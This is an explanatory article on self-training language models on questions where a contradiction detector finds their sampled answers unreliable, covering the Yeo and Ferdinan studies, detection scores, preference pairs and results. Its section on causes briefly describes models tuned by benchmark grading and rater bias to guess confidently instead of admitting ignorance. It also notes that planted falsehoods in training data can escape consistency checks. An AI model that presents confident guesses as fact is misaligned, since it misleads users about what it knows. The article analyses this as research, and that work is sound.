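# Reducing hallucination by self-training a language model on what it does not know

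## Hallucination, self-training and the idea of unknown data

Self-training on unknown data is a method for reducing hallucination in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model answers each question in a large set several times, a detector picks out the questions with unreliable answers, and the model then trains only on those questions. In the fullest version, the model also generates the training answers. Researchers in Wrocław and Singapore described the method in two 2024 papers.

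A hallucination, also called a confabulation, is a fluent but false factual statement that a model presents as true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

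### Why a model states falsehoods

Sometimes the model lacks the fact. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It can work out much that it never saw when the material follows patterns, as spelling and grammar do, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by turning generation into a yes-or-no problem. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as a classifier by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. If that classifier cannot separate true birthdays from false ones, the model must place probability on false ones. They prove that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, less some correction terms. Those terms are small when each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that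 its probabilities match how often things occur.

For patternless facts, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training text. That number gives an estimate of how many never appeared at all, an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is a poor model of language.

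For the largest current models, though, missing facts seem to be the smaller problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storage from recall. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the fact, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked questions without the article's text, in different wordings and in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate reasoning before the answer). The definitions widen this gap somewhat, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two storage tests, but as recalled only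 if it answers all four recall questions correctly. Still, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model stored but could not recall directly, which would be hard to explain if the facts were absent.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, reached a similar view using a different method. They gave 16 open models the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The first token can give away part of the answer, but the gain does not come merely from supplying a token, because a random one lowered accuracy. They also found that the spread of probabilities over the first token predicts, imperfectly, whether the answer will be wrong.

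Missing facts and failed recall don't explain why a model answers instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the grading. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models to do well on these benchmarks tune them to guess. Of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for wrong answers accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

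Training on human ratings has the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a bias that the reward passes on to the model. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer may add to the problem. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that it strengthens false statements the model makes on the way to a correct answer.

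A model that lacks a fact needs to be shown it, while a model that stores the fact but fails to recall it reliably needs practice in retrieving it. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside because both can give inconsistent answers. In the self-training literature, an "unknown item" should therefore be understood only as a question on which a detector finds the model's answers unreliable, since the model may still store the fact.

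### Sampling, fine-tuning and pseudo-labels

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much. The model divides every score z by T before the conversion:

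pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the samples mostly agree. At T = 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, and samples often disagree even when one token is clearly the most likely at T = 1. How much a model's answers vary therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. Both founding studies sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1.0.

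Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on pairs of questions and answers. For each pair, it adjusts the model's weights to make the given answer more probable, token by token, without checking whether the answer is true. Traditionally, people wrote or vetted the answers, which is slow and expensive. Self-training is an attempt to avoid this work by training the model on answers it produced or selected itself. These answers, which nobody has checked against the truth, are called pseudo-labels.

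Self-training is older than today's language models. An early example of its use with them is *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), in which Huang, Gu and colleagues trained PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on reasoning problems without solutions. The model generated 32 chains of reasoning for each problem at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used the most common answer as the pseudo-label and fine-tuned the model on every chain that led to it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced this voting method, had already suggested this kind of training as a next step.

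The method worked because answers that more chains agreed on were more likely to be correct. Wrong majority answers tended to have support from fewer chains, so wrong pseudo-labels added fewer training examples. Huang and colleagues were stricter with questions the model had written itself, and kept only those it answered with high confidence.

### The bet on unknown data

Self-training on unknown data reverses this selection. Huang and colleagues trained on answers on which the model's samples agreed, while the 2024 work selects questions on which the samples disagree, on the reasoning that there is little to gain from teaching a model what it already answers reliably. This creates a problem the earlier method did not have, because a majority vote is a poor guide when the samples disagree. Both founding studies therefore use outside help to get better answers.

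The idea that a model has usable information about what it does not know predates the self-training work. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) traces this "self-knowledge" to work by Kadavath and colleagues. It also describes how Cheng and colleagues later sampled several answers per question and used thresholds to sort the questions into known and unknown, in order to teach a model to decline the unknown ones. The self-training work added the aim of teaching the model the answers to unknown questions.

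Its central assumption has two parts. The first is that variation between sampled answers indicates a gap in the model's knowledge. Kalai's three birthdays show why this is plausible, because a model that has learned a fact well concentrates probability on one answer, while a model that hasn't spreads it over many plausible ones. The inference can fail in both directions. A model's answers may vary on a question it could have got right, or it may repeat the same wrong answer every time. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that consistency checks miss the second kind of error.

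The other part is that training only on the gaps takes less compute and causes less forgetting, the loss through further training of facts or skills the model had before. Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, argue that training on questions a model already handles well risks forgetting for no gain. They also argue that it can penalize correct answers. Their training shows the model a preferred answer and a rejected one, and lowers the probability of the rejected one relative to the other. If the model knows the fact, the rejected answer is often correct too, so training may make a correct statement less likely. If the model doesn't know the fact, the rejected answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, when asked for the lead single from Fiona Apple's album *Fetch the Bolt Cutters*, their model wrongly named "Criminal"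 without the source text and correctly named "Shameika" with it.

The claim about cost is weaker than it sounds, because Yeo and colleagues ran the final training stage for 300 steps however many questions were selected, so their experiments show no saving in training compute. Selection also requires generating 21 answers per question (ten sampled with the source text, ten without, and one greedy), or about 121,000 for their 5,780 questions, while their unfiltered comparison would need eleven per question. The clearer saving is in human labour, since people wrote only a handful of example questions and answers.

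### From *Into the Unknown* to the four-step method

The approach began in February 2024 with *Into the Unknown* (Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko, 2024), which was revised that November. The paper represents all human knowledge as a space of points and calls a point on which the model hallucinates a "Point in the Unknown". A model would find these points by asking itself questions, look up the answers in an outside source, train on them, and repeat the process.

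When Ferdinan and colleagues asked models to pose questions that they could not answer, some mostly posed questions that they answered consistently. For one version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the detector flagged only 4% of the questions. Drawing topics at random raised that to 18%. Another version of Mistral, which the researchers later trained, produced 3,000 questions from random topics. The detector flagged 930 of them, or 922 without duplicates. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, then supplied reference answers, which the researchers checked by hand.

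Those reference answers also give early evidence on the first half of the bet. In 283 of the 922 cases, nearly a third, GPT-4o judged that Mistral's original answer had been about right. Ferdinan and colleagues called these cases "unsure" and the other 639 "did not know". The figure is rough because it depends on one model's judgement of similarity, but it fits the later findings that much of what a detector flags as unknown is knowledge the model has but doesn't recall reliably.

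In June 2024 Ferdinan and Kazienko returned to the idea with Wei Jie Yeo and two other researchers in Singapore, and the resulting paper appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a venue attached to one of the main conferences on language processing. Yeo and colleagues dropped the self-questioning and started from documents, 100 Wikipedia articles in each of ten topics, from geography to astronomy. Their procedure has four steps:

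1. In instruction generation, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, writes questions that the articles can answer.
2. In the SFT stage, the model trains on its own answers to two thirds of the questions and on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote with the article in view for the remaining third.
3. In preference labelling, the model answers each question both with and without the relevant passage in its prompt, and the procedure treats the answer given with the passage as the better one.
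4. In knowledge filtering, the procedure discards questions on which the model's answers with the passage contradict one another, and questions on which its answers without the passage already agree with the one given with it.

The remaining questions are used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the middle of the three models tested, 2,379 of 5,780 questions remained. "Self-training" is a slightly loose term here because GPT-3.5 contributes so much, but the preferred answers in the final stage do come from the model under training.

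Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the other models in both studies are of similar age and size. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Yeo and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist under another name because the terminology in this area is far from settled. Related work includes *KnowRL* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning and questions that the models generated themselves, but trains them to judge whether they can answer, which is a different skill from answering. *Unlocking LLMs’ Self-Improvement Capacity with Autonomous Learning for Domain Adaptation*, by Ji, Chen and colleagues, addresses self-improvement in new domains and notes that they lack the clear reward signals that mathematics and coding provide. Both founding studies stopped after one round of self-training, but *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs* treats the growth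 of hallucinations over repeated rounds of self-learning as a critical challenge.

The age of the models matters. If a frontier model already stores nearly all the facts in an encyclopedia, self-training on Wikipedia questions would mostly train it to recall them, so results from a 2023 model that lacked many of those facts may not predict well how much this training helps.

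## How the model's knowledge gaps are detected

A detector can only find gaps in subjects that its questions cover. Yeo's group derived the questions from documents, while Ferdinan's group had the model write its own.

### Where the questions come from

Yeo and colleagues cut their 1,000 Wikipedia articles into short passages and gave these to GPT-3.5 with a few sample questions. They had found that models without instruction training often wrote questions unrelated to the passage. The prompt asked for one detailed, objective question whose answer was in the passage and beyond dispute. It also forbade any mention of the document, because the model under test would have to answer without seeing it. GPT-3.5 did not always follow these instructions, and the researchers gave up on a question after several failed tries. They aimed for eight questions per article, or 8,000 in all, and had 5,780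 after removing duplicates. The question-writing prompt in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) also forbids references to the text, and it requires each question to include enough background to be understood.

Ferdinan and colleagues started without documents and compared four ways of finding topics:

- **Trending topics.** A Google Trends service supplied lists of popular searches, and the model wrote a question about each.
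- **Open generation.** The model proposed its own topics, then wrote a question that it believed it could not answer.
- **Six question words.** The model again proposed the topics, but wrote six questions each time, using what, who, why, where, when and how.
- **Random topics.** A program picked a random point in a "map" of topics, where related topics lie close together, and the model wrote a question about the topics nearest to that point.

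They scored the results in two ways. The curiosity score is the share of questions that differ from one another. A clustering program groups similar questions, and the score is the number of groups plus the number of questions that fit no group, divided by the total number of questions. The knowledge-limit awareness score is the share of questions for which the detector flags the model's answers as unreliable. The table gives both scores for the Mistral model they later trained and for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

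| Source of topics | Mistral: curiosity | Mistral: awareness | Phi-3-mini: curiosity | Phi-3-mini: awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trending topics | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Open generation | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Six question words | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Random topics | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Phi-3-mini was bad at predicting which questions it could not answer. When the researchers asked it for such questions, the detector flagged only 8% of them. Trending topics worked much better for this model, perhaps because some were newer than its training data. Random topics gave the most varied questions for both models, since models that choose their own topics tend to return to the same few subjects.

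Both scores are affected by things other than the quality they are named for. As a baseline, Ferdinan and colleagues used a dummy program that always returns the same text for the same prompt, and with random topics its curiosity score was 0.98. The high scores in the bottom row therefore reflect the variety of the topics more than anything about the models. A model can also get a high awareness score by being bad at answering. The version of Mistral without instruction training scored 0.76 to 0.82, far above the others. The researchers partly correct for this by averaging the two scores and multiplying the result by a brevity coefficient. The coefficient falls to zero when the questions are much too long or too short, and this version of Mistral had a combined score of zero.

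However, a brevity rule does not catch short questions that have no answer, such as how fast cats fly on Mars, the researchers' example of a question not worth learning. A model might well answer this question differently every time, which would raise the question's awareness score even though there is nothing to learn. Starting from documents largely avoids this problem because every question should have an answer in the text, but someone has to supply suitable documents.

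### The contradiction check

Both groups detect gaps with a technique from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). It measures how far a model's sampled answers contradict its greedy one. The check needs neither the model's internal probabilities, which companies often withhold, nor a database of facts. Its inventors tested it on short biographies written by GPT-3, after checking the sentences by hand. The version that both groups adapted works as follows:

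1. The model answers the question by greedy decoding. This is the answer under test.
2. The model answers the same question several more times by sampling. *SelfCheckGPT* used 20 samples, and both founding studies used ten.
3. A separate, much smaller language model compares each sentence of the greedy answer with each sample. Its training is in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It produces a raw score for each of these possibilities.
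4. A formula turns the raw scores for implication (z_e) and contradiction (z_c) into a probability of contradiction, ignoring the "neither" score:

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

5. The program averages this probability over all the samples, then over the sentences of the answer.

Ignoring the "neither" score affects samples that are about something else. If the classifier finds no sign of implication or contradiction, the two raw scores may be about equal. The probability of contradiction is then near 0.5, so an irrelevant sample counts as halfway to a contradiction.

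Ferdinan and colleagues call the final average for a question x the hallucination score, h(x). It runs from 0, when every sample supports the greedy answer, to 1, when every sample contradicts it. They treat a question as unknown if h(x) is at least 0.5, a threshold they chose because it is the midpoint of the scale. They did not tune it on questions with known answers. The *SelfCheckGPT* variant that did best in the original tests prompts another large model to judge whether the answers agree. Ferdinan and colleagues preferred the small classifier because it is faster and does not depend on a second large model.

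The score h(x) measures whether a model repeats itself, not whether its answers are true. Ferdinan and colleagues state that they assume the model learned mostly from correct text. If a falsehood appeared often enough in the training data, by accident or because someone planted it, the model may repeat it every time and get a score near zero.

### Scoring against the document

Yeo and colleagues keep the classifier but change what it compares. They first put the relevant passage in the prompt and have the model answer by greedy decoding. This document-grounded answer, written y_c*, serves as the reference. The model then gives K more answers with the passage in view (the set Y_c) and K without it (the set Y_r), with K = 10. The two scores are averages over these sets:

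S_L = (1/K) Σ S_C(y_c*, y_c), summing over the answers y_c in Y_c

S_K = (1/K) Σ S_C(y_c*, y_r), summing over the answers y_r in Y_r

Yeo and colleagues define the contradiction score, S_C, as the probability that the classifier gives to the contradiction class for a pair of answers. The names of the two averages are easy to misread. A high consistency score, S_L, means that the answers given with the passage are inconsistent. A high knowledge score, S_K, means that the model's unaided answers contradict the grounded one, so the procedure treats the fact as unknown. A question stays in the training set only if S_L is below 0.5 and S_K is above 0.5.

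The first condition keeps unreliable answers out of the training data. The model later learns to prefer the grounded answer, and if it answers differently each time it reads the passage, its greedy answer is a poor training target. This condition removed few questions. It discarded 598 of 5,780 for TinyLlama, the smallest model with 1.1 billion parameters, 40 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 26 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Almost all of the selection in the larger models therefore comes from S_K.

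Yeo and colleagues apply both conditions after the SFT stage. A model that has only been pretrained may contradict itself because it has not yet learned to answer questions, and filtering at that stage could misclassify those contradictions as missing knowledge.

Comparing whole answers also misses some partial errors. For example, the procedure classed as known a question about which film Will Smith made with his son Jaden in 2013 and how it was received. According to the article, critics panned the film, *After Earth*. With the passage, Llama 2 reported negative reviews. Without it, the model named the right film but reported mixed reviews and praise for the visual effects. Yeo and colleagues consider the second answer acceptable, though it is wrong about the film's reception.

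*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) scores the uncertainty of each claim in a sentence separately, because a single score for the whole sentence doesn't show where a mistake is. Its example is "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the date should be 1903. The sentence as a whole gets an uncertainty score of 0.52, while "Polish physicist" gets 0.08 and "1901" gets 0.81.

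### Four cases

An invented example shows what these scores can and cannot detect. A passage reports that a town's observatory opened in 1931, and the question asks for the year. The classifier gives a contradiction score of 0.95 to two answers with different years and 0.02 to two answers with the same year. In every case below, the model's answers agree with one another when it is given the passage, so S_L is 0.02 and the first condition is met.

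| The model is… | Answer with the passage | Ten answers without it | h(x) | S_K | Yeo's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stably right | 1931 | 1931 every time | 0.02 | 0.02 | discards it as known |
| wavering | 1931 | 1928 four times, 1931 three times, 1935 three times | 0.58 | 0.67 | keeps it as unknown |
| stably wrong, but the passage corrects it | 1931 | 1928 every time | 0.02 | 0.95 | keeps it as unknown |
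| stably wrong, and it ignores the passage | 1928 | 1928 every time | 0.02 | 0.02 | discards it as known |

Neither method flags a question that the model consistently answers correctly. Both flag a question when the model's answers vary, but they compare the samples with different answers. Ferdinan's score uses the model's unaided greedy answer, which here is 1928. Six of the ten samples contradict it, so h(x) is (4 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.95) / 10, or about 0.58. Yeo's score uses 1931, which seven samples contradict, so S_K is about 0.67.

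The methods give different results when the model is consistently wrong on its own but the passage corrects it. Without the passage, the model gives the same wrong year ten times out of ten, so those answers alone can't distinguish it from a model that knows the date. S_K detects the error only because the model gives a different answer with the passage, which can be compared with the unaided one.

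If the model repeats 1928 despite the passage, that advantage disappears. All 21 answers agree, both of Yeo's scores are close to zero, and the procedure classifies the question as "known". S_L does not catch the error because it measures whether the answers given with the passage agree with one another, not whether they agree with the passage. The error does not become a training answer, but the training does not correct it either.

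S_K can also be high when the model already knows the answer, because a high score shows only that reading the passage changes the answer, not that the change is an improvement. Suppose the model knows that the observatory opened in 1931 but consistently misreads the date in the passage as 1913. Its scores are then identical to those of the model that the passage corrects, so the procedure keeps the question, with 1913 as the preferred answer.

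*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, and found that a consistency-based detector did about as well as guessing on them, or worse. These errors are not rare. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one group of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Detectors that use the model's internal signals may do better. *GRADE* (2026) collected 500 questions that a model answered with the same wrong answer each time. A consistency check identified none of them as gaps, because the answers never varied, while a detector based on the model's gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) identified 72.6%.

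### In what sense the method is "reference-free"

Yeo and colleagues describe their detection as reference-free. This is true of the classifier, which estimates whether two answers contradict each other without consulting any source. They preferred it to FActScore, which breaks an answer into small factual claims and checks each against a knowledge source, because FActScore takes much more computation on a large set of questions.

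The full procedure does use a reference, since the grounded answer comes from a Wikipedia passage. Everything S_K adds to h(x) depends on that passage being relevant and correct. A company applying the method to its own field would not need people to write the answers, but it would need documents it trusted and a reliable way to match each question to the right one. Yeo and colleagues did not need a separate matching step because they generated each question from its passage.

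Another version, tested without the document, takes each sampled answer in turn as the reference, compares it with the others, and treats the answer that conflicts least with the rest as the best. This version is fully reference-free, but it cannot correct an error that the model repeats every time. It also worked less well in training for all three model sizes.

### How often the detector is wrong

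The best evidence on false alarms comes from Ferdinan and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4o judged that Mistral had answered 283 of the 922 flagged questions (31%) about right. Many of those answers were probably only partly right. In a separate test on the flagged questions, GPT-4o gave one point for an answer that captured the meaning of the reference and half a point for one that was partly correct. Mistral averaged 0.19 before training, but would have averaged at least 0.30 if all 283 answers had earned full marks. The 0.19 average also means that Mistral had answered at most about 19% of the flagged questions fully correctly. Even these questions may have been worth selecting, since a model that answers correctly only some of the time could still benefit from training on them.

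The founding studies do not report a matching figure for the knowledge gaps their methods miss. Ferdinan and colleagues collected reference answers only for the questions the detector flagged. They counted the other 2,070 of Mistral's 3,000 questions as known because the model answered them consistently, but some of those answers may have been consistently wrong. Yeo and colleagues judged their filter by how well models performed after training on the data it selected, which tests whether the selected data is useful but not how many errors the filter misses.

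### Thresholds and the number of samples

Both groups began with a threshold of 0.5, but the same inconsistency score can reflect different levels of ignorance in different models. In Ferdinan and colleagues' results, the average h(x) on flagged questions was 0.73 for both Mistral and Phi-3-mini, yet GPT-4o gave Mistral's answers an average of 0.19 for correctness and Phi-3-mini's 0.39. The comparison is loose because the two models had written different questions.

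The scores depend on how a model spreads its probabilities as well as on what it has learned. Two models might both prefer the right answer, but the one that gives more probability to the alternatives will produce more contradictory samples at the same temperature. Yeo and colleagues warn that a threshold of 0.5 may not suit every model because of such differences between model sizes. At that threshold, their procedure kept 4,172 questions (72%) for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, but only 2,379 (41%) for the 7-billion and 2,234 (39%) for the 13-billion one. At 0.8, it kept 2,035, 1,053 and 946. They expected larger models to know more, so the method should produce some of this drop with model size, but the counts alone cannot separate greater knowledge from more uniform answers.

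They argue that a more capable model needs a higher threshold because its answers with and without the passage differ less. But if a capable model's scores are lower across the board, a fixed threshold already flags fewer of its questions, which could equally be a reason to lower it. Their experiments support the advice better than this reasoning does, because a higher threshold generally led to better results after training, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter model. The results also suggest that a threshold of 0.5 let in too many false alarms.

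With the contradiction scores in the observatory example, S_K exceeds 0.5 when at least six of the ten unaided answers contradict the grounded one. At that threshold, a model that gives the wrong year five times out of ten counts as knowing the date. S_K exceeds 0.8 only when at least nine answers contradict the grounded one. Raising the threshold therefore removes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and keeps those on which it almost never gives the grounded answer. Some of these will be stable errors, which h(x) cannot detect. At 0.8, the procedure relies mostly on the document rather than on inconsistency among the model's answers, which was the original idea.

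Drawing more samples makes the procedure less likely to flag a known question by mistake. Suppose a model's answers contradict the grounded one 30% of the time, so the question should count as known. With one sample, the procedure would wrongly flag it 30% of the time. With five, at least three would have to contradict the grounded answer, which happens about 16% of the time. With ten, at least six would have to, and that happens about 5% of the time.

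Yeo and colleagues' experiments broadly support this. Models did worse when their training data was selected using a single answer per question, but five samples worked almost as well as ten. The number of samples mattered less for larger models, whose answers vary less. Halving K from ten to five would reduce the answers needed for detection from 21 per question to 11. However, taking more samples cannot expose a stable error, because the model repeats it in each one.

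### Detectors with more than two categories

Later work uses finer distinctions than known and unknown. SliCK uses four categories, and the more recent *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives each question a graded score. The researchers sampled repeated answers, with three example questions in the prompt because a model fresh from pretraining may not follow instructions reliably. They compared each answer with the correct one by exact match, by overlap in wording and by the judgement of another language model, since exact match alone would have missed correct answers in different words.

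In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) sort questions into "mastered", "confused" and "missing". They sample several answers to each question, check them against the correct one, and measure the model's uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its answer. They then give these results to the model and have it assign the category. The model answers mastered questions accurately and with low uncertainty. On missing questions, its uncertainty is high and it shows little sign of knowing the fact. Confused questions fall in between, where the model has partial knowledge but uses it unreliably. For missing facts, they build training examples that state the basic information, and for confused ones, they clarify the question and break it into smaller parts.

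This better matches the distinction between a missing fact and a failure to recall it. A stable error still does not fit neatly into the scheme, because it combines low accuracy with low uncertainty. But Chen and colleagues can still tell that the answer is wrong by comparing it with the correct one. The main drawback of both newer detectors is that someone must supply a correct answer for every question, which self-training was meant to avoid.

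## How the model writes its own labels

Yeo and colleagues have the model write its own answers while it reads the source text, so they don't need a supplied correct answer for each question. A newly pretrained model has not been trained to do this, so the procedure first prepares it.

### From first answers to preference pairs

In this SFT stage, the model answers its two thirds of the questions, about 3,850, from memory, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format. GPT-3.5 answers the rest with the passage in view, and the training prompts for those questions also include the passage. SFT on the combined set teaches the model to answer questions with or without a passage. The answers from memory contain the model's existing mistakes, and training on them makes those mistakes more likely. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the correction to the next stage.

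The tuned model then answers every question again, now without examples in the prompt. The greedy answer it gives with the passage in view, y_c*, becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer, y_l, is whichever of the ten unaided answers contradicts the chosen one most:

y_l = argmax S_C(y_c*, y_r), over the answers y_r in Y_r

The ten answers sampled with the passage serve only to compute S_L, and none of them becomes a training answer.

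In the observatory example, three of the wavering model's ten answers gave the correct year, 1931. Picking the rejected answer at random would penalize the correct year 30% of the time, while picking the most contradictory one avoids that. But this rule doesn't account for how common each error is. Since 1928 and 1935 contradict 1931 equally, a trivial difference in wording could decide between them. Training may then discourage a rare error instead of the model's usual one.

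The Fiona Apple question gives an example of a useful pair. The chosen answer names "Shameika" in a single sentence, while the rejected one names "Criminal" and describes its catchy melody and its lyrics about being arrested. The answers differ in length and detail as well as in the title, and nothing in the pair marks the title as the part that matters. From many pairs like this, a model might partly learn to write shorter answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

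The answers in the Will Smith pair are too similar to be useful, since they differ mainly in how they describe the film's reception. Such pairs penalize largely correct answers and can also make training unstable, according to Yeo and colleagues.

A pair can also be reversed, as when the model misreads 1931 as 1913 and training favours the misreading. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, studied this problem in a large set of ordinary preference data, where the preferred answer is sometimes the false one. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models they tested, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. They then used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or not, swapped the pairs in which a false answer was preferred to a true one, and gave extra weight to pairs with one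 true and one false answer. All seven models hallucinated less than with standard DPO, and six hallucinated less than before either kind of training. GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, so the same mistakes may affect both the labels and the test. Yeo's procedure does not swap reversed pairs.

### How much of the labelling is the model's own

The model being trained writes both answers in every pair. The facts in the chosen answers come from Wikipedia, and the model learned to answer from a passage by training on about 1,930 answers from GPT-3.5.

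The two stages also use the same questions, which makes the model's contribution harder to isolate. For a third of the questions, the model has already trained on GPT-3.5's answer with the same passage in the prompt, so its own grounded answer may partly repeat GPT-3.5's. For the other two thirds, it has trained on its own answer from memory, which probably makes its later answers from memory more alike. If that first answer was wrong, SFT may turn an occasional error into a regular one. Comparing the model's answers with the passage can still expose the error, but checking only whether they agree with each other would be less likely to find it.

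### What the document contributes

To measure the passage's effect, Yeo and colleagues also trained each model on pairs from the fully reference-free version. In these pairs, the chosen answer is the most consistent of ten that the model gave from memory, and the rejected answer is the least consistent. Training therefore steers the model towards what its own answers tend to agree on.

They compared each trained model with its SFT version on 200 new questions. GPT-4 was given the article and judged twice which answer was more truthful. If its two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie. The table gives the percentage of questions that each trained model won and lost.

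| Model size | With the passage: win | With the passage: lose | Without it: win | Without it: lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 54.0 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| 7 billion | 40.4 | 9.9 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| 13 billion | 36.9 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 28.5 |

Most of the gain depends on the passage. With it, wins exceed losses by 38, 30.5 and 24.9 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Without it, the margins are 12.4, 2.6 and −1 points. With 200 questions, the last two are too small to distinguish from no effect.

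Yeo and colleagues suggest that larger models vary less between samples, which leaves too little difference between the chosen and rejected answers for the training to have much effect. The numbers of questions that pass their filters are at least compatible with this. But if this were the reason, the 13-billion-parameter model should have kept most of its old answers, and GPT-4 should have declared more ties. GPT-4 instead declared fewer, picking a winner in 56% of that model's comparisons without the passage, against 48.9% with the passage and 48.2% for the 7-billion model without it. These differences are also within the range of chance, but they are in the opposite direction from what the explanation predicts.

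When the model's ten answers to a question largely agree, the least and most contradictory ones may differ only in phrasing or a side detail, and either is about equally likely to be more truthful. Training on such pairs would still change the model's answers, making them worse about as often as better. Errors that the model repeats across its answers would add to the problem, because the consensus is then wrong. Checking a sample of the chosen and rejected answers against the articles would show how often the chosen answer is more truthful.

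### Labels from confidence alone

Labels without a reference text had worked better in an earlier study, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which used long answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 then split each text into individual claims.

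They scored the texts in two ways. The reference-based score is FActScore, here the share of claims that a small fact-checking model classifies as supported by Wikipedia. For the reference-free score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group of equivalent ones, and the text's score is the average over its claims. The questions have to be unambiguous, because one like "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" allows both "the cello" and "basketball", which could split the answers and lower the score even if the model can reliably name his instrument.

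In every possible pair of texts on the same prompt, the higher-scoring text became the chosen answer for DPO. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, minus any ties.

The reference-free score, as Tian and colleagues describe it, does not depend on whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. If a biography gives New York as Ma's birthplace but Llama 1 answers "Paris" 19 times out of 20, the claim still scores 0.95. The score therefore favours texts that keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently, even if some of their claims contradict its usual answers.

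The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per text, with the percentage correct in brackets.

| Model | Labels | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Medical: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | none (SFT only) | 13.8 / 12.2 (56.8%) | 10.8 / 6.3 (63.0%) |
| Llama 1 | reference-free | 10.6 / 2.9 (78.3%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64.2%) |
| Llama 1 | reference-based | 14.8 / 3.8 (81.2%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (70.7%) |
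| Llama 2 | none (SFT only) | 12.2 / 5.2 (70.1%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (63.5%) |
| Llama 2 | reference-free | 11.3 / 2.1 (84.6%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70.4%) |
| Llama 2 | reference-based | 17.1 / 2.0 (89.5%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78.3%) |

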